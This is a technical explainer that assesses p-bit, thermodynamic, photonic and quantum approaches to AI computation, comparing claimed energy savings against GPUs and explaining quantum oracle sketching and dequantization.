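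Jelinčič and colleagues chose transistors over magnetic junctions because, they argue, manufacturers have not yet tightly integrated the junctions with commercial CMOS. Commercial MRAM already combines the two, but its makers design the junctions not to flip at random.

### Extropic's image generator

Extropic's design uses a chain of small models because a single large one is slow to sample from. In training, a computer adds noise to pictures in several steps until only random pixels remain, and each Boltzmann machine in the chain learns to undo one step. To generate a picture, the first machine starts from random bits and passes a slightly cleaner picture to the next. Extra links tie each pixel to its value in the noisier picture, so each machine has to make only small changes and never has to turn a picture of a shoe into one of a shirt.

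Jelinčič and colleagues tested chains of two to eight machines on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel clothing pictures, after reducing every pixel to black or white. Each machine has a 70-by-70 grid of p-bits, most with 12 neighbors. Of these 4,900 p-bits, 834 hold data and the rest are hidden variables that help the model represent patterns. For comparison, the researchers ran three kinds of conventional image generator on Nvidia A100 GPUs, including a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that produces a picture in one pass.

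The energy per picture is approximately

E = T × K × N × E_cell,

where T is the number of machines, K the number of sampling rounds (250), N the number of p-bits per machine and E_cell the energy of one update. The detailed estimate of 1.6 nanojoules per machine implies 1.3 femtojoules per update. Eight machines would use about 13 nanojoules. A VAE with similar picture quality used 150,000 nanojoules on the A100, almost 12,000 times as much.

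Only the random-bit circuit ran on a chip, and it accounts for about a quarter of the estimated energy per update. Jelinčič and colleagues used physical models to estimate the energy of the weighted sums, the wires and the clock signal, and simulated the image generation on a GPU. They say their model almost certainly underestimates the energy a complete device would use, though usually by less than a factor of ten.

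The GPU baseline also makes the gain look larger. Jelinčič and colleagues rate the A100 by its 32-bit arithmetic, at about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J, which implies that the VAE needs about 2 million FLOP per picture. An H100 at its full 16-bit efficiency would use 1,400 nanojoules per picture, only about 110 times the estimate for the p-bit chip. Small models rarely use a GPU that efficiently, but for a provider generating many pictures at once, the ratio could be much closer to 110 than to 12,000.

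The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, where Jelinčič and colleagues added a conventional network to translate between p-bits and colors. The combined system needed 65,000 network weights to match a conventional generator with about 500,000, and the team estimated that it used roughly a tenth of the energy in total. The p-bits did most of the computation, but the remaining network limited the energy saving, as Amdahl's law predicts.

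### Magnetic p-bits and thermodynamic computers

University groups are still working with magnets. Researchers at Tohoku University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, made an unstable magnetic device that produces random numbers from a bell curve instead of zeros and ones, according to Spintronics-Info's *Researchers develop spintronics platform for energy-efficient generative AI*. The two universities also worked with TSMC on a component for larger p-bit machines. UCSB ECE's *New Digital Design Facilitates Scalable Probabilistic Computing* presents the component as a way to make machine learning more efficient. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) cites an integrated circuit that gets its randomness from magnetic tunnel junctions, and extends the approach to variables that can take any value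 in a range. Much of this research concerns optimization, such as finding the best of many possible schedules, where random search is already a standard method.

P-bit machines belong to a broader field called thermodynamic computing, which uses the natural fluctuations of a physical system to calculate. The start-up Normal Computing built an early example, a circuit board with eight linked analog cells, and described it in *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023). To invert a matrix, the board's operator sets the strengths of the links to match the matrix and lets the voltages fluctuate until they reach thermal equilibrium. The voltages' covariances, which measure how they vary together, are then proportional to the entries of the inverse. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) simulated a similar system whose own motion turns noise into pictures of handwritten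 digits without a neural network.

Normal's first chip, CN101, is digital but uses random numbers throughout its calculations. The company first tested it in August 2025, according to ARIA's *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). ARIA, a British government research funder that supports the project, says the target of Normal's roadmap is a 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency and that it is still unclear how far the approach can scale.

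*AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (Coles, 2026) reports results from Normal's CN101 chip. One chip generated handwritten digits, and six together generated CIFAR-10 pictures that closely matched those of a conventional computer. The chips worked on all hundred layers of the calculation at once and needed 62 times fewer clock cycles than they would have needed one layer at a time. Coles compares CN101 with itself, not with a GPU, and gives no energy figure. Working on all the layers at once produces a result sooner, but it also keeps more circuits active in each cycle, so it doesn't necessarily save energy.

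Coles says Normal has since shifted its focus to running language models with analog computing inside memory. In December 2026, the company presented Monad, a language-model accelerator that AI agents designed in about 40 days. Monad runs on an FPGA, a digital chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

### Extropic's chips in 2026

Extropic reports in *From One to One Billion* (2026) that it has shipped dozens of desktop systems built around X0, a small test chip. In the summer of 2026 it finished designing a much larger chip, Z1, with 269,568 p-bits, each linked to 16 neighbors. Z1 should update its p-bits 50 million times per second and draw less than one watt. Customers are due to get early access in 2027, along with a cluster of a billion p-bits. Extropic (2026) announced that the US Department of Commerce had signed a letter of intent in July for up to $75 million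 in funding.

The company estimates that Z1 will use 13 femtojoules per sample, ten times the figure behind the 2025 result. At that rate, the eight-machine image generator would use about 127 nanojoules per picture, and its energy advantage would fall to about 1,200-fold over the measured A100 and 11-fold over an ideally used H100. However, the two designs differ, since Z1 has more links per p-bit and runs about five times faster.

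### Can p-bits run language models?

Frontier language models need only one random number per token, to choose among the likely next words. A dense model with a trillion weights does about two trillion operations per token, so even if generating the random number took a thousand operations, eliminating that step would save only one part in two billion of the work.

P-bits would therefore have to take over the multiplications as well. They can do some of this, because each p-bit computes a weighted sum next to the circuits that hold its weights. But transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, rely on dense matrices, in which every output depends on every input. If four p-bits represent each number, as in Extropic's scheme, a layer with 512 inputs would need 2,048 links per p-bit, while Z1 has 16. The chip also has to average many random samples to get an accurate number,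 and each additional bit of precision takes four times as many samples.

Supporters of p-bits answer that developers should change the models. Jelinčič and colleagues argue that transformers suit GPUs because their designers had GPUs, and that other hardware might have led to other models. Guillaume Verdon of Extropic told Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that AI suits random devices because it is all about shaping probability distributions. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) makes a more specific proposal for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in steps. Each step combines a neural-network calculation with a random draw, and designers can choose how much work each does. If sampling takes little time and energy, the random draw can do more. Coles sees the need for new models as a weakness of p-bits, since customers want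 to run the models they already have.

Extropic tried such a redesign in September 2026. Its *Z1T* (2026) describes small transformer-like models in which each output depends on only four inputs. Z1 chips would compute these sparse layers, and an FPGA would do most of the rest. Extropic projects a 139-fold energy saving over an H100 running at 10% of its peak speed, or 14-fold over one at full speed. These projections leave out the final readout (the dense layer that scores every token in the vocabulary) and data transfer between the chips. The table adds the readout. Its H100 figures assume GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Extropic's figure for energy per operation.

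| Energy per token (microjoules) | Z1 with FPGA, projected | H100 at 10% of peak | H100 at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the readout | 0.29 | 41 | 4.1 |
| With the readout | 136 | 132 | 13 |

The saving disappears when the readout is included. This problem may be temporary, because a more efficient chip could do the readout, which is also a much smaller share of the work in a large model. Even without the readout, the FPGA would use 97% of the Z1 system's energy. Extropic expects that a chip designed for such models could take over more of the FPGA's work and be up to 1,000 times as efficient as a GPU.

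A more serious problem is that the comparison counts the energy the H100 uses to multiply by zeros. In a layer with 512 inputs, the sparse model uses four and the H100 processes all 512, which is 128 times as much work. If the H100 could skip the zeros, it would use about 0.03 microjoules per token, a ninth of the Z1 system's total. Extropic points out that GPUs can't skip scattered zeros efficiently, but GPU owners would instead run a dense model that predicts text equally well.

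Extropic estimates that its sparse models need about ten times as much training computation as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict text equally well. It argues that p-bits are about 1,000 times more efficient per operation, which would leave a 100-fold gain. But none of its sparse models has matched GPT-2 yet, and the estimate extends a trend to nearly 50 times the computation of the largest training runs behind that trend.

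Z1's limited capacity is another obstacle. It has about 2.1 million links, and each weight uses four of them, so a model with a trillion weights would need nearly 1.9 million chips. Together they might draw less than two megawatts, but the chips would probably cost far more than the electricity they saved.

A fair test would compare the electricity used per token by a sparse and a dense model that predict text equally well. Extropic would run the sparse model on Z1 cards and the dense one on a current GPU serving many users, and count all the electricity, including that used by the readout and the companion chips. It would have to repeat the test at several model sizes, because sparse models may fall further behind dense ones as they grow. The planned billion-p-bit cluster could hold about two billion weights, enough for a useful comparison. If p-bits kept at least a tenfold energy advantage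 up to that size, developers would have good reason to redesign larger models around them. If the advantage shrank as the models grew, p-bits would be more useful for optimization and other tasks that consist mostly of sampling.

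## Processors that multiply with light

Language models need dense matrix multiplications, which p-bits handle poorly. Photonic processors do them with laser light. The light carries the inputs, and optical components that represent the weights dim it or shift its phase as it passes through the chip. Two companies described large photonic processors in publications in 2025, but the one that runs neural networks uses more energy per operation than a GPU from the same period. So far, data centers use light more for links between chips than for computation.

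### How light multiplies and adds

A photonic chip guides light along waveguides, thin strips of silicon or another material that infrared light can pass through. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits a beam between two waveguides and joins it again. If both halves arrive in step, all the light leaves through the main output. If a heater or a voltage delays one half by half a wavelength, the halves cancel there. For a delay φ, where 360° is a full wavelength, the output power is

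P_out = P_in × cos²(φ/2).

P_in represents the input number and the cosine term represents the weight. A delay of 120° lets a quarter of the light through, so an input of 0.8 milliwatts comes out as 0.2 milliwatts. If several interferometers send different wavelengths to one photodetector, its current is proportional to the total power, which is the sum of the products. Interferometers can also form a mesh in which beams mix. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) explains that each interferometer in the mesh acts as a 2-by-2 matrix, and the mesh combines these into a much larger matrix.

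A ring resonator is a waveguide bent into a circle next to a straight one. Light enters the ring if its wavelength fits around the circle a whole number of times, and other wavelengths pass by. Slightly heating the ring changes how much light it removes at its wavelength. One straight waveguide can therefore carry many inputs at different wavelengths, with a separate ring applying the weight to each. Rings are much smaller than interferometers but more sensitive to temperature, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

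An electronic chip charges wires and switches transistors for every multiplication, whereas a photonic chip multiplies as light passes through it. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that the photonic chip uses energy mainly at its edges, where data enters and leaves. Multiplying a vector by an N-by-N matrix takes N² multiplications but has only N inputs and N outputs, so the energy per multiplication should fall as the matrix grows.

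### An energy budget

*LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) estimates the energy of an 8-bit photonic processor built from interferometers. Each multiply-add (one multiplication and one addition) takes 0.02 picojoules. Converting an input from digital to analog takes 2 picojoules, and converting an output back takes 4. For an N-by-N optical core, the energy per multiply-add is therefore

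E = 0.02 + 6/N picojoules.

Nvidia's B200 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, or 0.44 picojoules per multiply-add.

| Core size | Optical energy per multiply-add (pJ) | Compared with the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.52 | 3.4× more |
| 16 × 16 | 0.40 | 1.1× less |
| 64 × 64 | 0.11 | 3.9× less |
| 128 × 128 | 0.067 | 6.6× less |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.026 | 17× less |

The energy per multiply-add depends on the size of the core, even if the model's matrices are larger. Skalli and Brunner (2026), in *The thin line for optical neural networks towards broad practical relevance*, explain that a large matrix must be split into core-sized tiles, each with its own conversions. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes 4,096 tiles on a 64-by-64 core, and the energy per multiply-add stays at 0.11 picojoules. Some recent cores are far smaller. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in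 *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, built a complete rack-mounted system around a core with nine inputs and three outputs.

Larger cores lose more light. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) puts the loss at 0.2 to 0.5 decibels per interferometer stage. After 64 stages, between 5% and 0.06% of the light would remain, so the laser would have to be more powerful to compensate. The paper therefore proposes joining many 4-by-4 cores. This would reduce the loss but use more energy on conversions than a B200 uses in total.

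The budget also leaves out memory. If a chip fetches an 8-bit weight from HBM and uses it for 300 tokens, the fetch adds 0.13 picojoules per multiply-add, twice the optical energy of a 128-by-128 core. The B200's figure already includes its HBM, so counting the fetch would cut the core's advantage from 6.6-fold to about 2.2-fold. The core would keep more of its advantage in training, where each weight is used for thousands of tokens.

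### The Lightmatter and Lightelligence processors

Lightmatter, a company in California, and Lightelligence described their processors in *Nature* in April 2025. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) attributes Lightelligence's device to a team in Singapore. Both processors use photonic chips joined to ordinary CMOS control chips.

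| | Lightmatter's Envise | Lightelligence's PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cores | Four, each 128 × 128 | One, 64 × 64 |
| Photonic components | About 1 million | Over 16,000 |
| Precision | 16-bit block format | 7.61 bits on average |
| Speed | 65.5 trillion operations per second | 3 nanoseconds per matrix multiplication |
| Power | 78 W electrical, 1.6 W optical | – |
| Tasks | Image recognition, language, Atari games | Optimization problems |

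Envise is the more relevant of the two for AI. It runs both the image-recognition network ResNet and the early language model BERT without changes. Liu and colleagues report that it kept 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

The 16 bits describe the number format, not the precision of the light. In Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, chief executive Nick Harris explains that each block of numbers shares one scale factor. The optical core works with the scaled numbers at lower precision, and digital circuits then restore the scale. The processor also amplifies the analog result before converting it to digital form, which preserves small differences but can cut off the largest values.

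Lightmatter's Envise processor does 0.82 trillion operations per joule, counting the optical power. At 16 bits, a B200 should do about 2.25 trillion, or 2.7 times as many. Matching the speed of one B200 would take 34 Envise processors, which would draw 2.7 kilowatts. Envise uses 2.4 picojoules per multiply-add, 36 times what the energy budget predicts for a core of its size. This is partly because dedicated circuits have to stabilize each of its million photonic components against changes in temperature.

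Envise also makes little use of the speed of light. Its four cores have 65,536 multiplying units, and each unit does only 500 million multiply-adds per second, well below the clock rate of a GPU. Each core measures 14 by 24.96 millimeters, or about 21,000 square micrometers per weight. Dense SRAM could store about 800,000 bits in the area used for one weight.

PACE's strength is its short delay. It solves optimization problems by sending a list of 64 zeros and ones through the optical core, comparing the results with thresholds, and repeating until the values settle. GPUs are inefficient at this because the steps are small and each has to wait for the one before. Dumé reports that PACE solves an Ising problem, a standard test of this kind, in 5 nanoseconds and is 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. The 5 nanoseconds probably refer to a single step, because each step takes 3 nanoseconds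 and two would take 6. At that rate, PACE does about 2.7 trillion operations per second, far too few to compete with a GPU on large matrices.

### Faster chips in 2026

*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, April 2026) reported the strongest measurements of the year. The chip uses homodyne detection. One laser beam carries the inputs and another carries the weights, one number after another. Where the beams meet, a pair of detectors produces a current proportional to the product of the two numbers, and the charge adds up over time. Because the weights stream in, the chip needs modulators only along two edges of the grid instead of one for every weight.

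The chip has 256 by 256 multiplying units, each less than a third the size of Envise's. With 8 by 8 channels running in parallel at 120 billion steps per second, or about 15 trillion operations per second, it reached up to 7 bits of precision. Zhou and colleagues report that 256 by 100 channels reached 6 bits and a total of 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations per second, in the same range as a B200. They also used the system to generate correct tokens with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights.

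The larger total probably combines channels that ran at different times or carried copies of the same data, because a 256-by-100 grid needs 356 independent signals and the system had 64 transmitters. Such projections are common in the field. *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) describes another system with a projected speed of 262 trillion operations per second, but the experiments used one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time.

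Zhou and colleagues say the design allows 330 trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, the whole system would have to run on 20 watts at its highest speed. But 356 signals, each carrying 128 billion 6-bit numbers per second, add up to 34 terabytes per second, more than four times what HBM supplies to each chip in Epoch AI's example. Even if all the data came from SRAM, reading it would take about 15 watts, leaving 5 watts for the lasers, converters and everything else.

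The precision also depends on how it is defined. In a February paper from the same group, *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (Zhou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a typical error of 4% counts as about 6 bits. Morison and colleagues use an engineering standard that compares the error with that of an ideal digital converter and gives results 1.8 bits lower. By that standard, a 4% error is slightly less than 4 bits.

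Morison and colleagues modeled a different kind of photonic processor, which sends many wavelengths through the same modulators. Their estimates include the power used by the lasers, modulators, amplifiers, detectors, converters and temperature control, but not by memory. The best designs reach 3.9 trillion operations per joule at 2 bits, 1.4 trillion at 4 bits and 0.025 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's B300 reaches 12.3 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, although its floating-point format is not directly comparable.

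Precision is so demanding because the signal has to stand out more clearly from the noise. Splitting the light among more channels weakens the signal in each, and the amplifiers that restore it use power and add noise of their own. Halving the amplifiers' power would improve efficiency only 1.1- to 1.5-fold. Using more wavelengths also lowers the maximum speed of each. At 4 bits, the number of wavelengths multiplied by the number of steps per second can't exceed about 1.1 trillion, so 35 wavelengths could each run at about 30 billion steps per second. These limits don't apply directly to Zhou and colleagues' chip, which uses a single wavelength.

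### The case for and against optical arithmetic

Light in a waveguide travels no faster than a signal in a good electrical line, as Zhu and colleagues note, but it avoids the delay in an ordinary chip's wires, which grows quickly with length and with the number of circuits attached. Light crosses a centimeter-scale chip in under 100 picoseconds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* describes a network that separates overlapping radio signals in under 15 picoseconds, less than a thousandth of the time an electronic system needs, using less than one-seventieth of the power. Shortening these delays matters little for large language models, because loading the weights from memory for each token takes far longer.

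Sending many wavelengths through one component is more promising. Splitting Infinity's blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* expresses skepticism about unconventional computing in general but calls optics the best contender, because a component that costs ten times as much might carry 100 times the data. Very large systems would also benefit from the falling energy per operation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which optical hardware saved energy mainly with large models and large batches. Peter McMahon of Cornell University told Quanta Magazine that, in his group's simulations, a sufficiently large optical system could within a decade run some AI models over 1,000 times as efficiently as the electronic systems of that time. He called it "maybe a 10-year project" if it succeeds.

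That would require cores much larger than 128 by 128, and optical components can't shrink much below the wavelength of light. There is also no dense optical memory. A model with a trillion weights would fill the cores of 15 million Envise processors, so the weights have to be stored in electronic memory and loaded into the optical cores a portion at a time. Attention makes this harder because it multiplies numbers that change with every token, and many interferometer meshes can't be adjusted quickly enough to keep up.

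The simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers are also hard to compute with light, because beams of light barely affect one another. Most designs convert the results back to electronic form for this step. Some optical resonators can respond to light levels close to a single photon, but Skalli and Brunner say these resonators accept such a narrow range of wavelengths that connecting many of them is practically impossible. They also say that digital arithmetic has a fundamental advantage over analog for tasks that need an accuracy better than one part in 10,000.

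Even if all these problems were solved, photonic processors would mainly speed up arithmetic-heavy work such as training and processing prompts, and they would still need expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Optical links between chips

Lightmatter no longer puts optical arithmetic first. Harris presents Envise as research and says the problem to solve today is "interconnecting millions of chips." He argues that moving data for AI already takes at least as much time and energy as computation. Splitting Infinity reports that other optical-computing start-ups have also turned to optical links and presents this as a bad sign for optical arithmetic. Sales of links could still help pay for better photonic manufacturing.

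Fast electrical signals fade within a few meters of copper cable, which limits how many chips a manufacturer can connect closely. Light can carry the same data across a whole data center. The chips still calculate electronically, but small optical transmitters and receivers beside them replace the copper. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists 114 terabits per second, or about 14 terabytes, for Passage, Lightmatter's optical link platform. Each GB200 chip gets 8 terabytes per second from its own high-bandwidth memory. With links this fast, a chip could read its neighbors' memory about as quickly as its own.

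Larger groups of chips can generate text faster because each chip holds a smaller part of the model. If Epoch AI's example used 144 chips instead of 72, reading all the weights would take 0.43 milliseconds per token instead of 0.87, provided the links between chips were fast enough. In training, if chips reach 40% of their peak speed, perfect links could make a run at most 2.5 times faster. The gain would probably be much smaller, since chips also lose time for other reasons.

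Optical links are already in use. Google has 136-port optical switches that use mirrors to direct light from one fiber to another (Downing, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*, 2026). PsiQuantum, which develops photonic quantum computers, has made an on-chip switch that loses less light than rival designs, but it has only eight ports and is still a laboratory prototype. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says the company showed four racks of production hardware in late 2025, including a link that sends 16 wavelengths in both directions through one fiber. Nvidia and TSMC are also working on photonics, but only for communication, according to Skalli and Brunner.

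Optical arithmetic is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Q.ANT demonstrated a language model running on a photonic processor and an AMD GPU. The photonic processor handles some operations, including Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) reports that commercial systems combining two generations of the processor are due in the second half of 2027.

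## Quantum algorithms that learn from ordinary data

Quantum computers use interference between the possible states of a set of quantum bits, whereas photonic processors use interference between light waves to multiply numbers. Each added quantum bit doubles the number of possible states, which has raised hopes that quantum computers could learn from data with exponentially less time or memory than ordinary computers. In April 2026, researchers proved that quantum computers can learn some simple models with exponentially less memory. An ordinary computer with enough memory may still learn those models faster, and the proof does not cover the neural networks used in modern AI.

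### Qubits, interference and queries

A quantum bit, or qubit, has two amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. If neither is zero, the qubit is in a superposition. A measurement gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size (the Born rule). Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. In general, n qubits have 2ⁿ, so 30 qubits have about a billion. One operation can change all of them at once, but measuring 30 qubits yields only 30 ordinary bits and destroys the superposition.

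Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other. Suppose a function f gives 0 or 1 for each of two inputs, and a user wants to know only whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. An ordinary computer has to evaluate f twice. A quantum computer starts with equal amplitudes for both inputs and flips the sign of the amplitude wherever f is 1. It then mixes the two amplitudes, so that the amplitude for measuring 0 becomes

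½ × ((−1)^f(0) + (−1)^f(1)).

If the two values of f are equal, the terms reinforce each other and the measurement always gives 0. If the values differ, the terms cancel and the measurement always gives 1. The quantum computer evaluates f only once, but the result shows only whether the values match, not what they are.

Each use of the function is called a query, and the operation that flips the signs is called a phase oracle. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, compares the data to a row of closed boxes. A classical query opens one box, while a quantum query interacts with several at once without revealing all their contents. A useful quantum algorithm must make the wrong answers cancel, and researchers have found a way to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

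### The 2009 algorithm for linear equations

In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a matrix of known numbers, b is a known list and x is the list of unknowns. Many methods in statistics and machine learning work mainly by solving such systems. An ordinary computer has to handle each of the N unknowns at least once, while the number of steps in the quantum algorithm grows only with the logarithm of N. The amplitudes of 30 qubits can hold a list of a billion numbers.

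A matrix stretches or shrinks a list by a fixed factor in each of several directions. Solving the equations means splitting b into parts along these directions and dividing each part by the factor for its direction. The quantum algorithm does all these divisions in superposition, which leaves the qubits with amplitudes proportional to x. Other researchers used the idea in quantum versions of several learning methods.

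One obstacle is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest factor to its smallest. Suppose the factors are 1 and 0.01, for a condition number of 100. Solving the equations means enlarging the second part of b a hundredfold relative to the first. A quantum computer can't enlarge an amplitude directly, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, so it shrinks the first part a hundredfold and measures an extra qubit to find out whether the attempt succeeded. In the worst case, b lies entirely in the first direction, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01², or one in 10,000. A technique called amplitude amplification reduces the work to roughly 100 repetitions. If the condition number grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, as it can in large problems, the exponential speedup disappears.

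Loading the data is a more general problem. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, point out that each quantum gate has a few adjustable settings, so putting N numbers into a quantum computer takes on the order of N gates. For a dataset of a billion numbers, even an algorithm with only 30 steps would first need about a billion loading operations.

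Quantum random access memory (QRAM) would do these operations in parallel, but it needs about N extra qubits. Correcting their errors might also take about N small classical processors, which could solve the original problem themselves. A simpler design loads the numbers one after another with few extra qubits, but it loses the large speedup and still needs ordinary memory to store the list of loading instructions.

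Reading the answer is also difficult. The solution may have a billion entries, but each run yields only about 30 bits, so writing out all of them takes about a billion runs. The algorithm is useful only for getting a summary of the solution, such as the total heat that part of an electrical network gives off.

Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) write in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that the gain machine learning gets from a fast quantum algorithm for linear equations frequently shrinks when researchers count all the computing resources a real problem requires. They add that outsiders often assume the gain is immediate, but many real problems "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped." The prospects are better for data that is already quantum, such as the state of a molecule in an experiment, because nobody has to load it from ordinary memory. Researchers have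 proved exponential advantages for some tasks with such data.

### How Ewin Tang removed a speedup

Even a perfect QRAM would not always give an exponential advantage. One of the most promising quantum learning algorithms, which recommended products to customers, seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

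The quantum algorithm assumed the data was already in a structure from which a computer could quickly prepare amplitudes. Tang noticed that an ordinary computer can use the same structure to pick entries at random with probabilities proportional to their squares, which are the same probabilities that measuring the quantum state would give.

Such samples are enough to estimate many sums without reading all the data. Take the lists x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 2), whose products add up to 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. The squares of the entries of x are 9 and 16, with a total of 25. A computer therefore picks the first position with a probability of 9/25 and the second with 16/25. It then calculates 25 × y/x for the position it picked, which is 8.33 or 12.5. On average this gives

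(9/25) × 8.33 + (16/25) × 12.5 = 11,

the correct sum. The typical error of one estimate is at most the length of x times the length of y, however many entries the lists have. A computer that averages enough estimates can therefore handle a list of a billion entries with no more samples than a list of a thousand.

Tang applied this kind of sampling to matrices of low rank, in which a few patterns explain most of the data. In data on customers' preferences, for example, a few tastes account for many choices. Replacing a quantum algorithm with a comparable classical one is called dequantization. In 2021 Tang also dequantized principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most.

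Dequantization usually leaves a polynomial gap, so the classical algorithm may still need, say, the square or cube of the number of steps the quantum one takes. Dequantization also doesn't work for every matrix. Any quantum computation can be rewritten as a system of linear equations with mostly zero coefficients, so a fast classical method for all such systems would make quantum computers unnecessary. Most researchers think no such method exists. But the equations that come from a quantum computation are very different from those that come from customer data.

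### Loading data one sample at a time

Zhao and colleagues at Caltech, Google Quantum AI, MIT and the company Oratomic aimed to save memory instead of time. In their method, quantum oracle sketching, the computer receives random samples of the data, uses each once and discards it. It never stores the dataset, so it needs no QRAM.

The simplest version builds a phase oracle for a function f with N possible inputs. Each sample consists of a random input x and the value f(x). If f(x) is 1, the computer rotates the phase of x's amplitude by a small angle,

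180° × N/M,

where M is the total number of samples. A full 180° rotation flips the sign. With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 samples, each rotation is 1.8° and each input turns up about 100 times, so the rotations add up to about 180° wherever f is 1. Where f is 0, the computer does nothing. At the end, the signs are approximately those that a perfect oracle would produce.

The result is approximate because chance makes some inputs turn up more often than others. An input that appears 110 times instead of the expected 100 gets a phase of 198° instead of 180°. Deviations of about 10 appearances in either direction are typical, and they become relatively smaller with more samples. The effect on the final probabilities depends on the square of the phase error, so it shrinks in proportion to N/M. For random rotations in general, the error would be about N²/M, and making it small would take far too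 many samples. Zhao and colleagues avoid this because the rotations for different inputs act on separate amplitudes, so their errors don't build up.

A useful algorithm makes many queries, and *Four Ways to Stream* (2026) notes that each of them uses up its own batch of samples. If an algorithm makes Q queries and may have a total error of ε, each query can contribute only ε/Q. Each batch then needs about NQ/ε samples, and Q batches need

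M ≈ N × Q²/ε.

The number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of queries. With a million inputs and an error of 1%, one query takes on the order of 100 million samples, and 100 queries take on the order of a trillion. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can do better than this quadratic growth. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* attributes it to the Born rule, because samples arrive according to probabilities, while queries act on amplitudes, and a probability is the square of an amplitude.

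*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) independently found the same pattern in a simulated search for related DNA sequences. With the total number of samples fixed at 32,768, the error roughly quadrupled each time the number of queries doubled, from 0.1% with two queries to 0.4% with four and 1.5% with eight.

For learning tasks, Zhao and colleagues extend the method from simple functions to lists and matrices, then run a quantum solver for linear equations. They measure the final state in many runs to extract the answer. An ordinary computer uses these measurements to build a small model that can make any number of predictions.

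### What the classification theorem says

The main application is a linear classifier. It represents each item, such as a film review, as a list of D features, for instance how often each word occurs. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. It labels the review favorable if the total is positive and unfavorable if it is negative.

According to the theorem, a quantum computer can learn to classify new items from a number of samples roughly proportional to N, the number of items in the dataset. The number of qubits it needs grows only as a fixed power of log D. A classical machine whose memory grows no faster than D^0.99 can't do the task with that many samples. For the theorem to apply, the data must be mostly zeros and have a moderate condition number, and the new item must not lie too close to the border between the two classes.

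The proof for classical machines relies on how much information they can carry forward. Zhao and colleagues construct a task in which each useful fact is scattered over a block of N samples, so a machine has to remember part of one block while it reads the next. If it has S bits of memory and reads M samples, it can carry at most about S × M/N bits across the boundaries between blocks. Suppose a classical computer needs Q_C queries for the task. Then S × M/N must be at least about Q_C. If it gets only as many samples as the quantum computer, about N × Q², its memory must satisfy

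S ≥ Q_C/Q²,

up to a constant factor. If the task takes a million classical queries but only 10 quantum ones, the classical machine needs memory on the order of 10,000 bits.

Unlike most claims of exponential quantum speedups, this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. It holds even if the classical machine has unlimited time, but not if it has unlimited samples. A small classical machine might succeed by reading far more samples if the data stays the same. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of extra samples needed grows faster than any fixed power of N when the data keeps changing but the underlying rule does not.

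The theorem shows that the quantum algorithm works on every dataset that meets certain conditions, even the hardest, and that no classical algorithm with little memory works on all of them. A small classical machine could still handle a particular set of film reviews easily, so the memory saving on real data has to be measured.

### Tests on film reviews and RNA

Zhao and colleagues tested two tasks, classification and principal component analysis, on four public datasets: film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, newsgroup posts, chemical compounds, and the RNA of about 68,000 blood cells. They compared how much memory different methods need to reach the same accuracy, counting logical qubits (error-corrected qubits) for quantum computers and stored numbers for classical ones.

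Zhao and colleagues report that the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits, about six orders of magnitude less than methods that store the whole dataset and four orders less than streaming methods, which read one item at a time and keep only the weights. Streaming methods can save memory by merging features, such as giving several words one shared weight, but this lowers their accuracy. More elaborate streaming methods, which keep separate weights for the most informative features, did not change the conclusion.

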